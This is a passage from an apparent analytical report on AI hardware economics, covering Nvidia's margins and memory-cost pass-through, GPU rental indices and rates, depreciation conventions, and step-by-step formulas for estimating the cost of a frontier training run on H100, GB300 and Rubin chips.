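| Sum | $369,000 | About $1.8 million | |
| Morgan Stanley's figure | $374,000 | About $2 million | |

The parts match the bank's total less closely for Rubin. If the bank had left out HBM, CPU memory at $18 per GB instead of $8 could also explain the difference, but it would be odd to count HBM for one rack and not the other.

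Nearly four-fifths of the $1.6 million increase therefore comes from additional flash and CPU memory, although the shortage has also raised the price of that memory. A forecaster who treats the whole increase as a rise in memory prices, and applies it to the HBM on the chip, will greatly overestimate Rubin's cost.

### Nvidia's margin

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware). The B200's estimated cost and price imply a margin of 80% or more on the bare chip.

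Gaming explains a little of the difference. S&P Global (2026) puts the margin on Nvidia's gaming products at about 58%. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, of which $7.2 billion came from the division that includes gaming. If that whole division earned a 58% margin, the data-centre business earned about 76%.

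Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the other equipment in Nvidia's servers and racks. If bare chips made up 70% of data-centre revenue and had an 80% margin, everything else would need a margin of about 68%, which is plausible. Reported margins also include losses that a bill of materials leaves out, such as the charges related to the H20, which lowered Nvidia's margin by almost five percentage points in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year.

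NVIDIA's company-wide margin has been steady from one generation to the next. NVIDIA (2025) reported 74.6% for the quarter to October 2024, when it was selling mostly Hopper, and 73.4% a year later, when it was selling mostly Blackwell. It expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 because it is honouring prices agreed before memory costs rose. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, the fall means about $4 billion of extra cost in that quarter. NVIDIA will charge more from February 2027 and expects the margin to recover to 72–73%.

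### If the cost of HBM doubles

Suppose a B200 sells at an 80% margin and its $2,900 of HBM doubles in cost. The new price depends on what the seller tries to maintain, such as its percentage margin or its dollar profit per chip.

| | Before | 80% margin held | Gross profit in dollars held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $6,400 | $9,300 | $9,300 |
| Gross profit | $25,600 | $37,200 | $25,600 |
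| Price | $32,000 | $46,500 | $34,900 |
| Price increase | | 45% | 9% |
| Gross margin | 80% | 80% | 73% |

If the seller keeps its percentage margin constant, each extra dollar of memory cost adds five dollars to the price, and the seller's profit per chip grows. If it keeps its dollar margin constant, the price rises by only one dollar. Forecasters who mention "passing on memory costs" therefore need to specify which margin they hold constant.

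Nvidia's plans for 2027 fall in between. Its customers have heard that prices will rise by more than 15% in many cases, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*. Suppose that every price rises by exactly 15%, that the margin ends up at 72.5%, and that customers keep buying the same mix of products. For hardware that sold for $100 in the quarter to October 2026:

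- The price rises to $115.
- Production cost, 27.5% of the new price, rises from $25.20 to $31.60.
- Gross profit rises from $74.80 to $83.40.

Each extra dollar of cost then comes with about $2.30 of extra price. The figure would be $2.00 if the average price increase were 10%, and about $2.60 if it were 20%. At $2.30 per dollar of added cost, the price in the B200 example would rise by about $6,700, or 21%.

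So Nvidia can truthfully say that its margin is under pressure while earning more on each unit than before. On this arithmetic, more than half of the 15% would go to Nvidia, although the Straits Times article presents the price rises as a sign of memory makers' leverage, which they do have.

### Scarcity or cost

Some buyers expect prices to fall once supply catches up and rival chips improve. Others think large, memory-heavy chips are inherently expensive to make. This disagreement matters most for forecasts that run past 2027.

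Nvidia's prices are hard to explain by cost. In 2023 an H100 sold for about twelve times what it cost to make. Gross profit also has to pay for chip design and software, but Nvidia's operating expenses are only about 9% of its revenue. Prices also responded to supply. The average Hopper price fell 17% between 2023 and 2025, while TSMC's packaging capacity more than quadrupled and production cost had no comparable fall. Rival chips sell for much less, as AMD's MI300X did in 2024, and Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7.

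Demand still exceeds supply, so NVIDIA has little reason to cut prices. Its executives said in the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' forecasts implied sales would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but that the company had enough parts for growth of only about 70%. It later raised that figure to 75%.

The cost argument better explains recent price changes. At the middle of the B200's price range, its extra hardware roughly accounts for how much more it cost than the H100. The steady company-wide margin also fits, since prices and costs rose together, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. When the percentage margin stays constant, profit grows along with costs, and holding a 75% margin while costs double requires the kind of market power that the other side describes.

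Both sides can therefore be right, because market power set the high starting level, and hardware and memory have driven much of the increase since. Forecasters need to know how far competition could push prices down.

If Nvidia earned the 60% margin that Broadcom may earn on Google's TPUs, a B200 would sell for $16,000, half its estimated price. Rubin probably costs around $9,000 to produce with HBM at $18 per GB and $19,000 with HBM at $53, if its other parts cost about what the B200's do. At a 60% margin, it would sell for about $22,500 with the cheaper memory, more than 60% below a price of $60,000. With the more expensive memory, it would sell for about $47,500, about a third below a price of $70,000.

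Competition is unlikely to lower prices soon. Rivals need HBM from the same three companies as Nvidia, whose share of the world's HBM supply rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. Nvidia also gets better terms because of its size. Chu and colleagues assume that Nvidia pays $6.77 per GB for the type of memory its CPUs use, while AMD pays $8.70 and the market contract price is $10.63. AMD's rack also has about twice as much of this ordinary memory as Nvidia's, and the companies that assemble the racks buy half of it themselves, so a shortage raises AMD's system price more than Nvidia's.

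Chu and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the capital cost per GPU of a Rubin system would be only 14–15% higher than that of AMD's competing MI400 series. This cost includes servers and networking as well as the chip, so it isn't comparable with AMD's discount of more than half on the MI300X. But it suggests that a buyer who switches to AMD will save much less than the old chip prices imply. Chu and colleagues also expected Nvidia's bulk buying to shield its customers from spikes in memory prices. By August Nvidia was raising prices anyway, so the protection was partial at best.

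Chips that cloud companies and AI developers design for themselves are probably the bigger threat. An analyst on Nvidia's August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Nvidia has invested in, were designing their own. Huang, then chief executive, replied that many such chips only run trained models and suit only one cloud. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and TPUs and Trainium already train large models. In November, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share, and Kress largely avoided the question.

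Even if the largest cloud companies' in-house chips succeed, many of Nvidia's other customers would still depend on it. In the quarter to October 2026, 44% of its data-centre revenue came from buyers other than those companies, such as smaller clouds, governments and ordinary businesses, few of which could design a chip. Direct competition for these buyers would have to come from AMD, or from Google if it sells enough TPUs to outsiders.

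### How long each cause will last

Extra hardware is permanent for a given chip, but the amount doesn't have to grow with every generation. Rubin has about as much silicon as the GB300 and the same amount of memory, while Rubin Ultra may have more of both. Forecasters should check the design of each new chip instead of assuming that the amount of hardware rises steadily.

Wafer prices seem likely to keep rising slowly as chips move to finer processes. Even a 50% increase would add only about $500 to the cost of a two-die chip, before the seller's margin.

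Packaging should be the first shortage to ease. Epoch AI's sources expect TSMC to have capacity for 90,000–110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia is also paying for capacity elsewhere. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. It also reports a plan for Kinsus to reserve more than 3.5 times as much capacity for Nvidia's substrates (the boards under the packages) as it does now.

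Memory will probably stay expensive through 2027. Kress said in August that memory prices were "headed even higher into next year", and Nvidia has been signing long contracts on that basis. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because of memory.

| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Commitments at July 2026 | Commitments at October 2026 |
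|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Almost all of the commitments Nvidia added between July and October were for fiscal 2028. It evidently expects supply to be tight that year, and it said in August that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of it. Its commitments for 2029 barely changed, so the contracts are much weaker evidence about that year.

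Long contracts also delay price changes. They kept HBM cheap in 2026 while ordinary memory tripled in price, and they could keep it expensive after the shortage ends. Switching suppliers is slow too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia posts 14th straight record quarter a week after Huang's exit* notes that memory makers design and test HBM for a particular accelerator, so a replacement needs new certification and design changes. A forecaster who expects ordinary memory prices to fall in 2028 should allow perhaps another year for accelerator prices to follow.

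Nvidia's margin may last longer than the other factors keeping prices up, or it may shrink first. Nvidia expects to keep its margin at 72–73% through fiscal 2028, which seems a safe forecast as long as it can sell everything it makes. But a drop in demand could cut the margin quickly, because Nvidia has promised to buy $203 billion of parts that year even if it can't sell the chips at today's prices.

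### Component prices in cloud companies' budgets

Higher component prices also inflate the spending plans that forecasters use to predict how much computing capacity will be added. Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to make nearly $800 billion in capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Those totals reflect both higher prices and more hardware, so forecasters have to estimate how much is due to prices.

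If Nvidia's revenue grows 75% in fiscal 2028, it will reach about $740 billion. The largest cloud companies supplied 52% of revenue in the latest quarter, and at that share they would supply about $385 billion. A 15% price rise on everything they buy from Nvidia would account for $50 billion of that, which equals a tenth of the planned $500 billion increase in their spending.

The true share is probably higher, because these companies also buy memory for their own accelerators and for ordinary servers. If everything they bought, including land and buildings, became 15% more expensive, inflation would account for $170 billion, about a third of the increase. That estimate is likely too high unless prices rise by much more than 15%.

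The same correction applies to Nvidia's own growth. With prices up 15%, revenue growth of 75% means only about 52% more hardware. A forecaster who converts next year's spending into chips at this year's prices will overestimate the number of chips.

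## Using rental rates and depreciation

In 2026 the price of renting an accelerator rose much faster than the price of buying one. The rent on a B200 more than doubled between January and October 2026, while Nvidia plans to raise its prices by around 15% in early 2027. A forecaster can work out the cost of a training run from either price, but the two results now differ a lot.

### A break-even rate for the GB300

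The break-even rate is the rent at which a provider covers all its costs, including finance, and makes no profit.

We use the GB300 as an example because purchase orders from 2026 give a recent price of $69,000 per GPU. Adding about $11,000 per GPU for storage and for networking between racks, from Patel and Nishball's figures for a GB200 cluster, brings the installed hardware to about $80,000. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt, the building, cooling and electrical plant for each GPU cost about $29,000.

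The other inputs are assumptions. The hardware lasts five years and has no resale value, finance costs 10% a year, and customers rent each chip 90% of the time. A level payment, like the one on a mortgage, covers both the loss of value and the finance:

annual payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the annual cost of finance and n is the number of years. At 10% over five years, the annual payment is 26.4% of the price, or $21,100 for $80,000 of hardware.

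| Item | Assumption | Per year | Per rented hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of hardware value | $80,000 over 5 years | $16,000 | $2.03 |
| Finance for the hardware | 10% a year | $5,100 | $0.65 |
| Building and plant, with finance | $29,000 over 20 years | $3,400 | $0.43 |
| Electricity | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1,500 | $0.19 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | 3% of the hardware price | $2,400 | $0.30 |
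| Total | | $28,400 | $3.60 |

Electricity is only about 5% of the total, so even a doubling of the power price would add less than 20 cents. Other inputs matter more:

| Change to one assumption | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| Large buyer pays $4 million per rack | $3.11 |
| Hardware lasts six years | $3.26 |
| Investors require 15% a year | $4.11 |
| Customers rent the chips 70% of the time | $4.63 |
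| Hardware lasts three years | $5.01 |

SemiAnalysis reports that long contracts usually earn the provider an annual return in the teens, so $4.11 is a fair guess at a long-contract price when there is no shortage.

Short-term customers were paying far more in late 2026. Nebius, a "neocloud", or specialist GPU rental company, raised its short-term rate for the B300, the GPU in a GB300, from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). An owner who earned $9.50 an hour 90% of the time would recover $80,000 in about 14 months, before financing costs.

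### Spot, on-demand and contract rates

On-demand customers can start and stop renting at any time. Providers set a fixed price and seldom change it, so higher demand fills data centres before it raises prices. Spot rental is normally cheaper because the provider can take the chips back at short notice. In a shortage, though, it can become very expensive. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon.

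Most rental spending is on contracts of three months or more, usually with about a quarter paid in advance. Contracts of four to five years are mostly for AI developers and often cover 50 megawatts or more. A provider can borrow cheaply against such a contract because the income is secure. Sometimes a large cloud company signs the contract and passes the chips on to the developer for a share of the revenue.

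A frontier developer that rents is likely to pay a four- or five-year contract rate for most of its chips. A reasonable estimate for GB300s under a contract signed before the shortage is $3–4 an hour. Developers have also been renting chips for shorter periods, at higher rates, to add capacity.

Contracts signed in late 2026 probably include a premium for scarcity. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports that providers increasingly ask start-ups to commit for three years instead of one and to pay 30–40% in advance. In China, the discount for a long commitment has almost disappeared. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports an October offer of 132,000 yuan a month for an eight-GPU H200 server on a five-year contract. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a month earlier, a buyer elsewhere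 in the country had budgeted up to 134,000 yuan for immediately available servers.

### How rental indices are made

SemiAnalysis publishes two measures of H100 rental prices. For the one-year contract rate, it surveys more than 100 providers and buyers each month and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks this range against transactions, including some that it arranged itself.

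The other measure is a composite index, which SemiAnalysis recalculates every hour in these steps:

1. Collect prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, and reduce each provider's prices to one.
2. Reject any price that has jumped implausibly far since the last one.
3. If a provider's price is missing, reuse its last accepted price for a limited time.
4. Take a weighted average in which the large clouds count for more.
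5. For the H100 only, blend in the contract survey gradually.

These steps protect the index from bad data, but they also make it slow to respond. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite H100 index fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose 38%. On-demand capacity had sold out by February, so nobody could rent at the index's posted prices.

Silicon Data (2025) adjusts its H100 index for location, cluster size, the links between chips and machine performance. Ornn, a company building a futures market for computing, publishes a more volatile index. In late May 2026 the two indexes were within a cent of each other, at about $2.64. But *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* describes Silicon Data's index as rising steadily and Ornn's as spiking to about $3.20 and then crashing. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal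 index shows* (2026) puts Ornn's peak at only $2.94, so the size of the spike is uncertain.

Advertised rates also tend to be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the H100 price in an index of neocloud transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate among 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

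### H100 rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis has the longest public series for the H100, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
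| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Rents fell for more than two years as supply grew. ARPU reports that Amazon cut some of its GPU prices by as much as 45% in June 2025. Most observers expected Blackwell's arrival to push Hopper rents even lower. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, was still describing the fall in December, two months after contract rates reached their low.

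SemiAnalysis attributes the rise that followed mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and wider use of openly available models. Component shortages also led server makers to raise prices, and some cloud operators delayed or cancelled new clusters as a result.

For later months, a forecaster has to rely on other series. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's H100 rate rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November but does not name the index behind its figures.

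### The B200 in 2026

Tunguz (2026), using Ornn's daily values, reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. That 114% rise started from a low point. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that the B200's rent had fallen to about 23% below its January level during the first quarter, which implies a January rent of about $3.00 an hour. The rise from the January level to $4.95 was about 65%.

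Tunguz expected the rent to settle above $5 for the summer, and it seems to have kept climbing. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Ornn, published changes in Ornn's rates since January. The two news reports of its figures disagree:

| GPU | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* | Asianet Newsable |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | +143% | +160% |
| B200 | +111% | +120% |
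| H100 | +54% | +35% |

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also says rents were 9% to 143% above a straight-line decline over six years. In the Russian article, 9% and 143% are the smallest and largest rises since January, so its author may have confused the two comparisons. The difference is small for the B200, and the October rent is roughly $6.30–6.60 either way.

Silicon Data listed the B200 at just under $5 in January and $5.50–5.80 in August, a much smaller rise from a much higher starting price. Nebius charged $8.50 on demand from October, and EconoTimes reports $9.52 for 28 November. A forecaster who compared Ornn's March figure with EconoTimes' November figure would find a fourfold increase, but much of it could come from the change of index.

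At November rental rates, older chips can also be cheaper for some training jobs. The H200 cost $6.88 an hour, 2.3 times as much as the H100, although it is no faster at arithmetic. The B200 cost 3.2 times as much as the H100 and is at most 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer could find enough H100s and run them at similar utilisation, each operation would cost less on them than on either newer chip.

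### How fast chips lose value

In economics, depreciation is the fall in an asset's value. A chip loses value mostly because better chips are released, long before it breaks. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% after one year and 38% after three.

They take this rate from the growth of price-performance. If new hardware offers 1.38 times as much computing per dollar as last year's, a year-old chip has to sell for 72% of its original price (1 ÷ 1.38) to compete. This assumes that buyers can get the new chip at its normal price. When they can't, they bid for old chips instead.

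The assumption worked well while supply was growing. Silicon Data's H100 index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, a rate of 29% a year. Contract rates also roughly followed the assumption until the autumn of 2025, though less closely than the index. A 28% annual decline from $3.05 in early 2023 predicts a one-year contract rate of $1.36 in October 2025, when the actual midpoint was $1.70. By April 2026 the prediction was about $1.16 and the actual midpoint was $2.40.

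Resale prices moved even further from the standard assumption. According to TecnoAndroid, Silicon Data reported in September 2026 that B200s were reselling at 158% of their launch price about a year after they became widely available. The assumption would have put them at 72%.

### Useful lives in company accounts

Depreciation is an accounting rule for spreading the cost of a purchase over several years. Most large buyers divide the cost equally over the hardware's expected useful life, so an $80,000 GB300 adds $16,000 a year to expenses over five years or $13,300 a year over six. The buyer pays the same cash at the start either way. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the useful lives that companies gave in their latest annual reports. These figures cover servers as a whole, since none of the companies lists GPUs separately.

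| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 for most equipment in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None |
| CoreWeave, a neocloud | 6 years | Raised from 5 in 2023 |

Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions on the same day. Amazon's change, for which it cited the faster pace of AI development, lowered its 2025 net income by $1.0 billion. Meta's change raised its 2025 net income by $2.59 billion.

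The investor Michael Burry argues that these useful lives are too long and that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He has called the practice a common modern fraud. Scaleway, a smaller cloud company, assumes a useful life of only three years.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, disagrees with the accusation of fraud. A useful life is the time a company expects to use its equipment, so two companies with different replacement plans can honestly choose different numbers. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also subtract their expected resale value, which narrows the difference in annual expense. A company that chooses too long a life has to report the loss later. Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early.

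Rental prices in 2026 support the longer estimates of chip life. Asianet Newsable reports that the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. Balaban, a GPU cloud executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, says that chips stay useful for longer than the six years usually assumed, though he has a commercial interest in that view.

Assuming a six-year useful life now looks defensible for chips that companies bought before 2024. It is riskier for chips bought at 2026 prices, because their owners must recover a higher cost and much of the chips' working life may come after the shortage ends.

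The dispute matters more to investors than to someone estimating the cost of a training run. Meta's new estimate cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. An analyst who used reported depreciation to measure Meta's computing costs would have mistaken this accounting change for a saving.

### Choosing between purchase prices and rents

Cottier and colleagues calculated the cost of frontier training runs from both rental prices and purchase prices. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average, which the researchers expected because most frontier developers own their chips or have private agreements. Estimated costs grew at nearly the same rate under both methods, 2.5 times a year with rental prices and 2.4 times with purchase prices. The data end in 2023, before old chips began to rise in price.

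The two methods have since diverged, as the H100 figures show. The purchase-based figures below start from Patel and Nishball's $31,250 for an installed H100 in August 2025 and apply the standard loss of 28% a year. Subtracting 86 cents of capital cost from their total of $1.42 leaves 56 cents for running costs, though this split is rough.

| Cost per H100-hour | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
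| Loss of hardware value | $0.93 | $0.79 |
| Running costs | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| Purchase-based total | $1.49 | $1.35 |
| One-year contract rent | $1.70 | $2.40 |
| Rent above purchase-based total | 14% | 78% |

For the 19 million chip-hours in the Llama example, the gap between the two estimates grew from about $4 million in October to $20 million in April, when the estimates were $26 million and $46 million.

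Both April figures can be correct, because they answer different questions. The owner of the chips spent no more than before. But by using them for training, the owner gave up the chance to rent them out at $2.40 an hour. The right method depends on whose cost the forecaster wants to know:

- **A developer that owns its chips:** use the price it paid, plus finance and running costs. Use current rents only to estimate the income it gives up by training.
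- **A developer with a long contract:** use the contract rate. If it is secret, calculate a break-even rate from hardware prices in the year of signing, with a 15% return for investors.
- **A developer that has to rent now:** use the current rate for a contract of the right length, from transactions if possible.

If the rental cost is within about 25% of the purchase-based cost, the choice between them hardly matters, given the other uncertainties. If the gap is wider, a forecaster should give both figures and say which buyer each applies to.

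Forecasts for later years should start from the break-even rate and treat any rent above it as temporary. A provider that can recover its investment in 14 months has a strong reason to buy more chips, and rents should fall once manufacturers can supply them. Rents could also fall below break-even, since an owner loses less by renting a chip out cheaply than by leaving it idle. In October 2025, a one-year H100 contract at the bottom of SemiAnalysis' range cost $1.45 an hour, about the same as Patel and Nishball's figure for an owner's cost.

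Cost estimates that are compared over time should all use the same method. At Ornn's rental rates, the estimated cost of a run using a fixed number of B200-hours would have more than doubled between January and October 2026, even if the developer already owned the chips.

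## Costing a single training run

A developer that owns its chips pays no hourly rate, so anyone costing its training run has to derive one from the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues price each chip together with its share of the cluster, work out what it is worth when training starts, charge the run for the value it loses during training, and add the cost of electricity. The result covers only the final run, which produces the released model.

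### From unit price to amortised cost

The first step adds the rest of the cluster to the price of the chip:

acquisition cost per chip = unit price × 1.64 × 1.23

The server factor, 1.64, is the average of the ratios of server price to GPU price for the P100 (1.54), the V100 (1.69) and the A100 (1.66). The network factor comes from a reference design for H100 clusters, in which the links between servers account for 19% of the total cost. Everything else accounts for 81%, so the factor is 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23.

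The second step allows for the chip's age:

value at start = acquisition cost per chip ÷ e^(0.322 × age in years)

The 0.322 is the standard loss of value, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. For GPUs, age is measured from 90 days after the chip went on the market, which is appropriate when the starting price is the launch price. A forecaster who starts from today's price for an old chip should set its age to zero, because that price already reflects the loss.

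The third step charges the run for the value it uses up:

hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

A year has 8,760 hours. A chip's value falls along a curve, but this straight-line approximation needs only chip-hours, which analysts can estimate more often than the number of chips or the length of the run. Over 100 days, the approximation overstates the loss in value by about 4%.

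The last step is energy:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × 0.75 × overhead × electricity price

Rated power includes the chip's share of the server. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Nvidia hardware draws 75% of its rated power on average. They add 10% for cooling and power distribution at the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere.

The model leaves out interest, buildings and data-centre staff. It also ignores the value that chips lose while they sit idle between jobs.

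### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, about three times as much as Llama 3 405B, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the run needs

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) = 70.2 million chip-hours

At $26,000 per module, each H100 costs $52,400 including its share of the cluster. The run uses 70.2 million chip-hours, which is 8,016 chip-years at 8,760 hours per year. Each chip-year costs 32.2% of the $52,400, so the run costs $135.5 million.

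| | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $26,000 | $43,000 | $65,000 |
| Acquisition cost per chip | $52,400 | $86,700 | $131,100 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Chip-hours | 70.2 million | 27.8 million | 17.4 million |
| Hardware cost | $135.5 million | $88.7 million | $83.8 million |
| Energy cost | $5.9 million | $3.6 million | $4.5 million |
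| Total | $141 million | $92 million | $88 million |

All the chips are new at the start. The energy row uses 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10% overhead and the server power per GPU from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which is 1,275 watts for the H100 and 1,944 for the GB300. The Rubin figure is an assumption, set at twice the GB300's power. Even a large error in it would change the total by only a few per cent.

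The GB300 cuts the cost of the run by about a third, but Rubin barely improves on the GB300 because the table uses 16-bit speeds. If a fifth of the operations stay at 16 bits and the rest move to 8, at the same utilisation, the hardware costs $81 million on H100s, $53 million on GB300s and $32 million on Rubin. A forecast for a frontier run in 2026 or later should start from those figures and assume lower utilisation if the developer is still learning to use the chip.

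### Replacing the factors for racks

The server factor was already too high for the H100. In a bill of materials cited by Epoch AI, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than its GPUs. The older comparisons used Nvidia's list prices for its own-brand servers, and large buyers rarely pay list price. Patel and Nishball's price for an installed H100 cluster was $31,250 per GPU, 1.2 times the $26,000 module price.

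The price of an NVL72 rack already includes the processors, the ordinary memory and the links between its 72 GPUs, so multiplying the rack price per GPU by the server factor of 1.64 would count them twice. The better method is to divide the rack price by 72, then add the cost of storage and the network between racks. Together, these two items came to about $11,000 per GPU in Patel and Nishball's GB200 cluster.

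| | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or rack price per GPU | $23,750 | $55,600 | $83,000–126,000 |
| Installed cost per GPU | $31,250 | $66,600 | $94,000–137,000 |
| Installed cost ÷ unit price | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Hardware cost of the 16-bit run | $81 million | $68 million | $60–88 million |

The GB300 column uses $4 million per rack, a large buyer's price. The Rubin column ranges from Bank of America's estimate to Bernstein's. Its figures are based on the probably optimistic assumption that the network costs no more than it did for the GB200.

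The paper's combined factor of 2.02 is too high for the H100 and GB300. It falls within the range for Rubin, but only by coincidence, because Rubin racks include extra memory and storage. Using actual system prices reduces the GB300's saving over the H100 from 35% to 16%, so applying one factor to every generation will overstate how quickly training gets cheaper.

High factors can partly offset the costs that the model leaves out. At a large buyer's break-even rate of $3.11 an hour, which includes finance, buildings and staff, the GB300 run costs $86 million, close to the first table's $92 million. But at Patel and Nishball's $1.42 an hour, the H100 run costs $100 million, far below the table's $141 million, so the two errors can't be relied on to cancel.

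### Which inputs matter most

The test case is the GB300 run, which costs $88.7 million in hardware using the paper's factors. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Cheaper case | Dearer case |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.10: $63 million | 0.18: $114 million |
| Utilisation | 50%: $71 million | 30%: $118 million |
| Server factor | 1.3: $70 million | 2.1: $114 million |
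| Unit price | $38,000: $78 million | $49,000: $101 million |

The ranges for depreciation and the server factor are Cottier and colleagues' 90% intervals. Depreciation has the largest effect, changing the cost by a factor of 1.8 across its range, compared with 1.7 for utilisation and 1.6 for the server factor.

That ranking holds only for new chips. When Cottier and colleagues varied the depreciation rate in the same way across their historical runs, average cost fell by only 15% or rose by 10%. A higher rate makes the run use up a larger share of each chip's value, but it also makes an older chip worth less when the run starts. With two-year-old chips, the GB300 run costs $47 million (range $40–50 million). At about three years the two effects cancel, so a small change in the rate barely changes the cost.

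The choice of method can matter more than the rate. A company that spreads the purchase cost evenly over five years writes off 20% of it each year instead of 32%, and would put the cost of the same run at $55 million. Both figures are estimates. The 0.14 is based on 32-bit speeds, and many chips gained value in 2026, so a model that includes lost value in the cost of the run may be counting a loss that did not happen.

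A forecaster can do more to improve the other inputs. Using system prices removes the need for a server factor, and a developer can measure utilisation on a small part of the cluster before committing to a run.

Cost estimates for past runs have much wider ranges than these, because the analyst usually has to guess the chip-hours too. Cottier and colleagues' 90% interval for a run on GPUs extends from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For Google's TPUs it extends from 0.2 to 5 times, because the chips' unit cost is also an estimate.

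### Acquisition cost and amortised cost

GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but its training run used up only about $40 million, and most of that gap follows from the formulas. The A100 went on sale in May 2020, and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run took three months, the chips were about 21 months old at the start, and $800 million of hardware was worth $455 million. Three months at 32.2% a year uses up 8% of that, or $37 million, which leaves about $3 million for energy. (The three months are an assumption, but a much longer or shorter run would not fit the published figures.)

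The $800 million is the capital that had to be available before training could begin. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider supplies that capital. The run itself consumed $40 million, which is the figure to compare with other runs or with the revenue the model earns. If a developer trained several models on the same cluster, adding up the acquisition costs of those runs counts the same chips each time.

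Acquisition cost also depends on the deadline. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, a developer needs the following hardware:

| | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,300 | 11,600 | 7,200 |
| Acquisition cost with the paper's factors | $1.53 billion | $1.00 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Acquisition cost at system prices | $0.91 billion | $0.77 billion | $0.68–0.99 billion |

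For a 100-day run on new chips, the acquisition cost is about 11 times the amortised hardware cost. Finishing in 50 days would take twice as many chips and double every acquisition cost, but the amortised cost would stay the same if utilisation did not fall on the larger cluster.

### The rental method

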